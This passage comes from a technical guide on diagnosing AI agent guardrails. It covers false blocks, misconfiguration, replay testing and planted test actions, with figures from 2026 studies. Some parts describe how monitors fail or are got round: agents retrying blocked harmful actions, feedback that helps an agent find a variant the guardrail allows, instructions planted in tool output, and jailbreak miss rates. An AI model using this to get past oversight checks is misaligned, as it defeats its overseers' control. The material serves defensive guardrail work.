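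LEANGUARD's way of recording a customer's consent would suit an emergency override, because each confirmation covers one exact action and works only once.

### Corrective feedback as a third verdict

Often a call is allowed but contains a mistake. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a guardrail that can pass a call, block it or return corrective feedback. The feedback works much like the "Guide" verdict in Strands Agents. If a call lacks a customer's ID, for example, the guardrail returns a message about the missing field and the agent tries again. After two failed retries, the guardrail blocks the call and alerts a person.

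The benchmark has 580 scenarios, such as managing a calendar or answering customers. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of them without the guardrail. With the guardrail, it completed 30 of those 151 (19.9%), but was wrongly blocked in two of the 429 scenarios it had completed before (0.5%). Chance variation between runs probably explains little of the improvement, since such variation should also have turned more than two successes into failures. Across six models, the guardrail raised scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Safety instructions in the prompt helped every model less than the guardrail did, and slightly lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's score.

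The 0.5% isn't comparable with the false-block rates of the other guardrails because it counts whole scenarios that ended badly, which leaves out unnecessary corrections that the agent recovered from. The checks were also mainly for mistakes in the task, such as creating a calendar event without first checking for conflicts, rather than for dangerous actions. They were performed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than by fixed rules. The same model had helped write the scenarios and judged the results, which may have favoured the guardrail.

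Corrective feedback works well for mistakes with a known fix. It is riskier when an agent is trying to get a forbidden result, because each explanation helps it find a version the guardrail will allow. Limiting retries, as this guardrail does, reduces that risk.

### Building the main-branch hook

The hook that blocks pushes to the main branch needs to run only for `git push`. Claude Code's filters can restrict it to that command, but Claude Code also starts the hook when it can't determine what a line will run, so the hook has to parse the command itself. If the destination is `main`, the hook denies the push with a message telling the agent to use a new branch and open a pull request.

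Whether this hook should fail open depends on what else protects the branch. If GitHub already refuses direct pushes, the hook can let commands through when it breaks, since little protection is lost. Otherwise, it should fail closed and block them. In an emergency, a developer can still push from her own terminal, because the hook checks only the agent's calls. GitHub's protection, if it's on, would block her too, so the team needs to decide in advance who can lift it and where they record the reason.

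Three tests would catch most of the faults described in this section. The first two check that the deployed hook blocks `git push origin main` and allows `git push origin fix-main-menu`. The third removes something the hook depends on and checks that the hook fails open or closed, as the developer intended.

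## How to diagnose a guardrail that keeps firing

Tests like these catch faults before a guardrail goes into service. If it keeps firing after that, a team can't tell why from the number of blocks alone. Forty blocks in a week could be forty dangerous actions, or the same script blocked forty times because of one missing setting. Before changing the live guardrail, a team can read a sample of the blocks, sort them by cause, and try each correction on recorded actions.

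### Sorting the blocks

A block can have four causes, which need different responses:

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Real harm | The agent tries to delete a production database that the user never mentioned | Keep the rule |
| Misconfiguration: a sound rule has the wrong settings | The agent uploads a report to the company's own storage, which is missing from the list of trusted places | Correct the settings |
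| Wrong target: the rule works as written but tests something other than harm | A rule against leaking passwords blocks an edit to `password_form.py` because of the file's name | Test something closer to the harm |
| Missing route: the block is correct, but it recurs because the agent has no permitted way to do its job | The agent keeps trying to push to the main branch because it can't open a pull request | Keep the rule and repair the workflow |

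To sort the blocks, reviewers need a log of each proposed action, the rule that stopped it, what the agent did next, and the exact input the guardrail received. The input matters because a block that looks foolish to an engineer may have been reasonable given what the guardrail received. Often, the information that only the engineer had needs to be added to that input.

The team should review a random sample of blocks. If it reviews only the ones that users complain about, it will miss those that the agent recovered from on its own. It should count distinct causes as well as blocks, because one bad rule can stop the same script many times. Mixing in some allowed actions and hiding the verdicts keeps reviewers from assuming that every action was blocked, and may turn up a few that the guardrail should have stopped but didn't.

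Two people should label each action independently, because even experts can disagree about whether an action is permitted. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three security specialists the policy and the evidence and had them label 200 requests as permitted or forbidden. All three agreed on 186. They settled the other 14 by discussion, which overturned the majority's label in three cases.

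### The settings test

A guardrail that blocks a harmless action may be misconfigured or may be checking for the wrong thing, and a single block isn't enough to tell which. To find out, the team collects harmless actions that the guardrail blocked and harmful actions that it should block, changes a setting, and runs both sets through the guardrail again. If it now blocks fewer harmless actions without letting more harmful ones through, it was misconfigured. If every change that reduces false blocks also lets more harmful actions through, the guardrail lacks the evidence it needs or tests the wrong property.

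The test rests on a classical statistical result that *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies to guardrails. For any fixed information about an action, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate. These pairs of rates form a frontier, and no rule or combination of rules using the same information can do better. If a guardrail is above the frontier, a better rule can lower one error rate without raising the other, but once it reaches the frontier, it can only trade one error for the other until it gets better information.

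Suppose a guardrail detects only whether an action sends an email, and emails make up 80% of harmful actions and 30% of harmless ones. If it blocks every email, it blocks 30% of harmless actions and misses 20% of harmful ones. If it blocks a random half of emails, false blocks fall to 15% but misses rise to 60%. No setting can keep misses at 20% and cut false blocks to 5%, but a guardrail that also checked whether the recipient was a stranger might.

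A team can't try every possible setting, so a few failed changes suggest but don't prove that the target is wrong. The test also needs enough harmful actions. A guardrail that catches all 20 harmful actions in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as about 14%. It would have to catch all of about 60 to bring that upper limit down to 5%.

Ray ran into this problem when testing 23 language models as judges on 97 ordinary requests and 35 attacks. He used half of the cases to choose each judge's threshold, with a method that guarantees an average miss rate below a chosen limit. At a limit of 5%, every judge had to block everything, because 17 or 18 attacks are too few to support the guarantee at any other setting, so we can learn little about the judges from that result. At a limit of 10%, one of the better judges, Gemma 2 9B, missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the ordinary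 requests.

### Settings that a team can correct

Jing and colleagues give a clear example of misconfiguration. Each scenario in their main test keeps the operation the same, such as a refund, and changes only the evidence about permission. An employee's authorisation might be active in one version and revoked in another. A model reviewed 160 such requests, half of them permitted. For each, it had to give a verdict and list the policy's requirements, its findings and its evidence.

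The model's answers often didn't fit the required format, and the software blocked any request without a readable verdict. The researchers then forced the output into the right format without changing the prompt. They ran each version three times:

| Model | Permitted requests completed, of 80: before | After | Forbidden requests carried out, of 80: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48, 45, 51 | 75, 75, 74 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
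| Qwen3.5-9B | 13, 10, 10 | 69, 68, 68 | 1, 1, 2 | 6, 0, 3 |

The larger model passes the settings test because it completed many more permitted requests and no more forbidden ones. The result is less clear for the smaller model. It also completed far more permitted requests, but across the three runs the forbidden requests it let through rose from four to nine.

In a separate run with the original format, the smaller model stopped all 80 forbidden requests, but 58 of them only because its verdict was unreadable. Repairing the format exposed mistakes that these failures had hidden. A log should record failed reviews separately from denials. Otherwise a team may overestimate how well a guardrail recognizes forbidden requests, and be surprised when a repair lets harmful requests through.

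A correction can also introduce new faults while improving the total. In one comparison, the repaired format completed 13 permitted requests that a simpler prompt had blocked, but it blocked two that the simpler prompt had completed: a delegated refund and a handover between clinicians. Jing and colleagues recommend choosing in advance a list of requests that must keep working, and treating any correction that breaks one of them as a failure, however many others it fixes.

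Potluri (2026), in *Five Layers Between Your AI Agent and a Production Outage*, describes correcting a guardrail in stages. The agent managed cloud servers, and the test consisted of 100 prompts, 60 of them dangerous. The article gives accuracy and false blocks for each version, and the misses follow by subtraction:

| Version | False blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| A general content guardrail | 40 | 0 |
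| Skips the content guardrail for low-risk actions | 18 | 3 |
| Also looks up which servers are in production | 8 | 3 |
| Also recognises more routine operations by keyword | 1 | 3 |

The first version must have blocked everything, since only 40 prompts were harmless. Skipping low-risk actions removed 22 false blocks but added three misses. The next two changes removed another 17 false blocks without adding a miss, so they were real improvements by the settings test. The longer keyword list corrected a setting, while the lookup provided evidence the guardrail had lacked.

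This is weak evidence, because Potluri apparently tuned the guardrail on the same 100 prompts used to score it. The figures also conflict with the claim in the article's headline that the single guardrail missed 18 of the 60 dangerous actions and the final system missed none. But the changes are sensible and resemble the trusted-environment settings of Claude Code's auto mode.

### Rules that test the wrong thing

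Many false alarms occur because an action resembles a dangerous one. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a small language model to check an agent's tool calls before they run. They then sorted all of its errors on five test sets, including 307 false alarms:

| Cause of the false alarm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 134 | 43.6% |
| Suspicious material that the agent handled safely | 79 | 25.7% |
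| Poor work mistaken for danger | 64 | 20.8% |
| Authorised action that was external or broad in scope | 15 | 4.9% |
| Other | 15 | 4.9% |

A payment tool is sensitive, but most payments are legitimate. The model's instructions already included the advice that sensitive tools are "not automatically unsafe", so adding that advice to a prompt probably won't fix this kind of error. In the 64 cases of poor work, the model more clearly flagged the wrong thing, since an inefficient plan may deserve criticism but isn't a safety risk.

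The researchers also tried several ways of making the model less suspicious:

| Training | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training on examples | 30.7% | 8.9% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Reinforcement learning that favours whichever group has more errors | 21.6% | 13.6% |
| Extra harmless cases | 15.5% | 23.8% |
| Fixed extra weight on harmless cases | 14.6% | 22.5% |

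Every method flagged fewer harmless cases than the initial training did, but missed more harmful ones. Given the settings test, we would expect this from a model that relies too much on how an action looks, but it doesn't prove that the model had reached its limit. On 100 other records that people had checked, the method that favours the weaker group made fewer errors of both kinds than standard reinforcement learning. It flagged 24% of the harmless records instead of 32%, and missed 12% of the harmful ones instead of 18%. These are differences of four and three records, so they could be due to chance.

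Better examples seem to help more reliably than a change in strictness. When Zheng, Li and colleagues added examples of agents using sensitive tools legitimately, the model's score on one test rose from 69.2 to 75.2. (The score, F1, combines precision with the share of harmful actions caught, so a model can't raise it just by flagging more.)

Some guardrails rely on a signal that can't distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that read a database record, plan an action and then carry it out, while other programs may be changing the same record. A common safeguard gives every record a version number and refuses the action if the number has changed. Suppose an agent is about to publish a data file that has passed its quality check. The version number changes if the file fails a second quality check, but it also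 changes if another program adds an audit note that leaves the file fit to publish, so the safeguard refuses in both cases.

The researchers tested three safeguards on 1,600 harmless changes each. The first blocked the action after any change in the system, so it blocked all 1,600 times. The second, the version check, blocked 80% of the time. The third rechecked the conditions for the action, such as whether the file still passed its quality check, and never blocked. None of the three allowed an unsafe action in the dangerous cases that those conditions covered, so the false blocks from the first two added no safety there.

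A rule with the wrong target may start firing more often even though nobody has changed it. In a simulation with 16 other programs writing to the database, the version check's false blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the share of harmless changes among those programs' writes rose from 10% to 70%. A team that saw this in its logs might look for a broken setting, even though only the mix of writes had changed.

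A narrower rule covers only the dangers its author listed. Zheng, Long and colleagues also tested five dangers outside the listed conditions, such as an approval that expires just before the agent uses it. The rule that rechecked conditions missed all five. The cruder version check stopped three, because they happened to change the record's version number. A team that replaces a crude rule should look for harm that the old rule was catching by accident.

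All three safeguards missed the other two dangers because the relevant change was in a different table. In one, the agent deleted a file just as another job came to depend on it. Adding a lookup in that table stopped the deletion if the other job had already saved its entry, but not if the job was saving it at the same moment. The researchers solved this by making the agent and the other job take turns. The agent then made no unsafe deletions in 100 trials, and the median time for a safe deletion rose from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

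A rule with the wrong target can also block too little. In Jing and colleagues' test, Qwen3Guard, which classifies harmful content, let through all 80 permitted requests, so users would have had no false blocks to report. But it also let through 72 of the 80 forbidden requests, because requests such as unauthorised refunds usually contain no offensive or dangerous text for it to detect.

A team can test whether a guardrail takes permission into account by using pairs of cases that differ only in who authorised the action. CAPER's safe twins, by contrast, kept the request the same and changed the harmful code. Ray built 123 pairs that differed only in authority. Both halves contained the same action and the same instruction, but in one the instruction came from the user and in the other from a tool's output, where an attacker could have planted it. A judge whose scores didn't depend on the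 source would rate the unauthorised half as riskier 50% of the time. The smallest of three models scored exactly 50%, a larger one 56.1% and the largest 96.7%. Adjusting the smallest model's threshold couldn't have helped, because its scores didn't depend on who gave the instruction.

### Moving the check or giving it more evidence

If a guardrail's false-block and miss rates add up to nearly 100%, it does little better than blocking at random. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, RoboSafe missed 7.2% of attacks with GPT-4o as the robot's planner, the best result of any guardrail tested. But it also intervened in 91.0% of safe instructions, so its two rates add up to 98.2%.

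Sometimes the rule is sound but runs at the wrong point. Llama Guard's extra false alarms on detailed plans, mentioned earlier, are an example. The table adds the attacks it missed and a second guardrail, EMBGuard, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner and text as the only input:

| Guardrail and position | Safe instructions blocked | Attacks missed, average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, before planning | 2.68% | 40.31% |
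| Llama Guard, after planning | 18.39% | 48.33% |
| EMBGuard, before planning | 18.06% | 32.06% |
| EMBGuard, after planning | 26.76% | 40.29% |

On average, checking before planning rather than after it reduced both false alarms and misses for both guardrails, so by the settings test the later position was a misconfiguration. But the later check was better against some kinds of attack. When attackers rewrote a harmful request in innocent words, Llama Guard missed 67% of the attacks if it checked before planning and 52% if it checked afterwards, perhaps because the plan showed what the robot would do. A team that expects disguised requests might choose the later check despite its extra false alarms, or use both checks.

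More evidence doesn't guarantee a better guardrail either. When EMBGuard was given the robot's camera image as well as its plan, false alarms fell from 26.76% to 18.12%, but missed attacks rose from 40.29% to 69.37%. The researchers suggest that the image, which mostly shows ordinary household objects, drowned out the signs of danger in the text. Ray's result is that extra information can't make the best possible rule worse, but a particular model may still use the information badly. New evidence therefore needs the settings test as much as a new threshold does.

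### Correct blocks that keep coming back

An agent that keeps running into the same correct block wastes time and gets more chances to do harm. If a guardrail misses 17% of harmful actions and the agent tries three versions of a harmful action, the chance that at least one gets through is about 43%, assuming the misses are independent.

Some of these attempts happen because the agent doesn't understand the block. Zheng, Long and colleagues gave four small language models different messages after 1,839 correct blocks. In every case the action had become unsafe, so trying it again was always a mistake:

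| What the message contained | Agents that tried again |
|---|---|
| The record has changed, with a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
| The record has changed, with its current contents | 26.6% |
| A condition for the action has failed, with the current contents | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, with the value that caused it | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the agent current information and telling it that a condition had failed. Telling it which condition had failed reduced retries by another 3.6 percentage points, less than the five-point threshold the researchers had set beforehand for a meaningful reduction.

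A clear message stops pointless retries, but it doesn't give the agent a permitted way to finish the task. If the user wants the website updated and the agent may not push to the main branch, somebody has to give the agent another way to publish. Meiklejohn's permit gate likewise lacked a quick way to do a rollback. If a guardrail blocks several attempts at one legitimate goal and a person then does the work by hand, that is a good sign that the agent has no permitted way to do it.

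A drop in blocks isn't enough to show that a repair worked, because weakening the rule would also cause one. The team should add the route without changing the rule, then check that the agent now finishes the job and that the guardrail still blocks a direct push.

### Replaying recorded actions

A team can test a correction without risk by replaying its log. It runs the recorded actions through the old and new versions of the guardrail and compares the verdicts. Both versions get the same actions, so differences in the agent's behaviour can't affect the result. Zheng, Long and colleagues compared their safeguards on the same 3,456 recorded proposals. The log must contain everything the new version uses. If the correction depends on who owns a server, for example, the log must record the owner as well as the commands.

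Jing and colleagues used saved verdicts to test the effect of adding a second reviewer and requiring both to approve. The 1,215 requests came from public examples for two access-control systems, whose software supplied the right answers. Adding Qwen3.5-27B after a weak reviewer removed 260 of the weak reviewer's 261 wrong approvals and wrongly blocked only eight more requests. Adding gpt-oss-safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B removed Qwen's single wrong approval but wrongly blocked 171 more requests.

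Whether the second reviewer is worthwhile depends on how common harmful actions are. Of the 1,215 requests, 448 were forbidden, a far higher share than in ordinary work. On these requests the second reviewer seems worthwhile, using the earlier estimates of 2 minutes lost per false block and 1,000 per harmful action. Its 171 added false blocks waste 342 minutes, and the one harmful action it prevents saves 1,000. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, the same error rates would add about 2,230 false blocks per 10,000 actions, wasting about 4,450 minutes and saving about 22. A replay should therefore weight its results by how often each kind of action occurs in practice.

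Replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a different verdict. Ray gives an example of two agents whose records are identical as long as nothing blocks them. After a block, one stops safely and the other tries another forbidden action. No analysis of the unblocked records can predict how well a guardrail would work on each agent.

He also ran 389 tasks with and without a guardrail. With a strict guardrail, 34 attacks succeeded only in the unguarded run and five only in the guarded run. With a more lenient one, 29 succeeded only in the unguarded run and 22 only in the guarded run. Some of these differences may be chance variation between runs, but a block can clearly make an agent try something else, which may be harmful. Replay is therefore useful for rejecting bad corrections, but a promising correction still needs to be tested with a running agent.

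### Log-only trials and planted actions

In a log-only trial, the new rule runs on live actions and logs the ones it would have blocked, while the old guardrail continues to do the actual blocking. The team can sort these would-be blocks before the new rule is able to interrupt anyone. If the new rule flags none of 3,000 harmless actions, its false-block rate is probably below 0.1%.

The trial provides much less evidence about harmful actions the rule misses, because real harm is too rare. It also doesn't show how the agent reacts to being blocked. To find out, the team can turn the rule on for a few users first and compare how many tasks their agents finish with how many other users' agents finish.

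Teams can keep sorting blocks after the trial if every block notice includes a button for reporting a mistake. The reports won't be a random sample, but they can quickly show which rule has started causing trouble. A rule that does badly can return to log-only mode until its owner fixes it. The precision a rule needs depends on the harm it prevents. By the earlier formula, with 2 minutes lost per false block, a rule against harm that takes 1,000 minutes to repair is justified if about one block in 500 is right, but a rule against a ten-minute mistake has to be right about one time in six.

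A guardrail that has stopped firing needs a different check, since it may be broken, like Rajiv's hook that searched for passwords using an empty list. Potluri set an alarm to go off if the guardrail blocked fewer than 70% of actions in any five minutes. That threshold might suit a test with mostly dangerous prompts, but in ordinary work, where a good guardrail might block half a percent of actions, the alarm would go off constantly.

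A better method is to have a test program send the live guardrail a dangerous-looking action at a random time each day and check that the guardrail blocks it. The action should do no damage if the guardrail fails, so it might upload an invented password to a server that the team controls, or delete a database created for the test. The program should also send a similar but harmless action and check that the guardrail allows it, since a guardrail that blocks everything would pass the first check. The log should mark both actions as tests so that they don't distort the precision figures.

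A fixed rule should never miss its planted action, so one miss means something is broken. A classifier with a 17% miss rate will let some planted actions through even when it works. Two misses in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time, so it's reasonable to investigate after two. The planted actions should also include a few dangers that the rule's author didn't have in mind, because a narrow rule tends to miss those.

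### An invented week of 40 blocks

In an invented example, a team's coding agents take 4,000 actions in a week, and the guardrail blocks 40 of them. Two engineers read all 40 and agree that 14 were right to block, so precision is 35%. Six of the 14 blocks stopped unrelated dangerous actions, such as deleting a colleague's test database. The other eight stopped two agents that repeatedly tried to push documentation straight to the main branch.

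The remaining 26 blocks stopped harmless actions. Twelve were uploads to the company's own storage. Three happened because the reviewing model returned an unreadable answer. Eleven came from a rule against leaking passwords, which blocks any command containing words such as "token" or "secret". The agents had been editing files like `token_parser.py`, which splits text into pieces and has nothing to do with passwords.

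The engineers replay these 26 actions along with 60 harmful ones they wrote for the test. The harmful ones include uploads of customer data to public folders in the company's storage. Without those uploads, the test couldn't show whether trusting the storage makes the guardrail miss data leaks.

| Change | False blocks removed, of 26 | Harmful actions caught, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54 |
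| Trust the private folders in company storage | 12 | 54 |
| Repair the format of the reviewer's answers | 3 | 54 |
| Remove "token" from the list of words | 7 | 49 |
| Require two words from the list | 9 | 46 |
| Apply the list only to commands that use the network | 5 | 51 |
| Replace the list with a search for real passwords in outgoing data | 10 | 54 |

Correcting the storage setting and the answer format removed 15 false blocks and added no misses, so both had been misconfigured. The word list had the wrong target. All three attempts to adjust it let more harm through, while replacing it with a search for real passwords removed 10 of its 11 false blocks and let no more harm through than before.

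The agents need another way to submit the changes in the eight blocked pushes, so the engineers give them a command that opens a pull request for documentation. The engineers leave the rule for the main branch as it is.

If the next week's work were the same, the guardrail would block seven actions instead of 40, and six of the seven blocks would be right. Precision would rise from 35% to 86%, although the guardrail would be no better at catching harm. The forecast is uncertain because the agents may do new things once their uploads succeed.

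At three minutes per block, the review takes the two engineers four hours in total. Removing 25 false blocks a week saves 50 minutes at two minutes each, so the team recovers the review time in about five weeks, or longer if it also counts the time spent writing the harmful test actions. The saving is modest, and a team with only five blocks a week might reasonably fix only the most common complaint.

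The engineers run the password search in log-only mode for two weeks before it replaces the list of words. They also test it daily by uploading an invented password to one of the newly trusted folders. If the upload gets through, the storage setting has switched off the password search for those folders, and they will have to change the order in which the two rules run.
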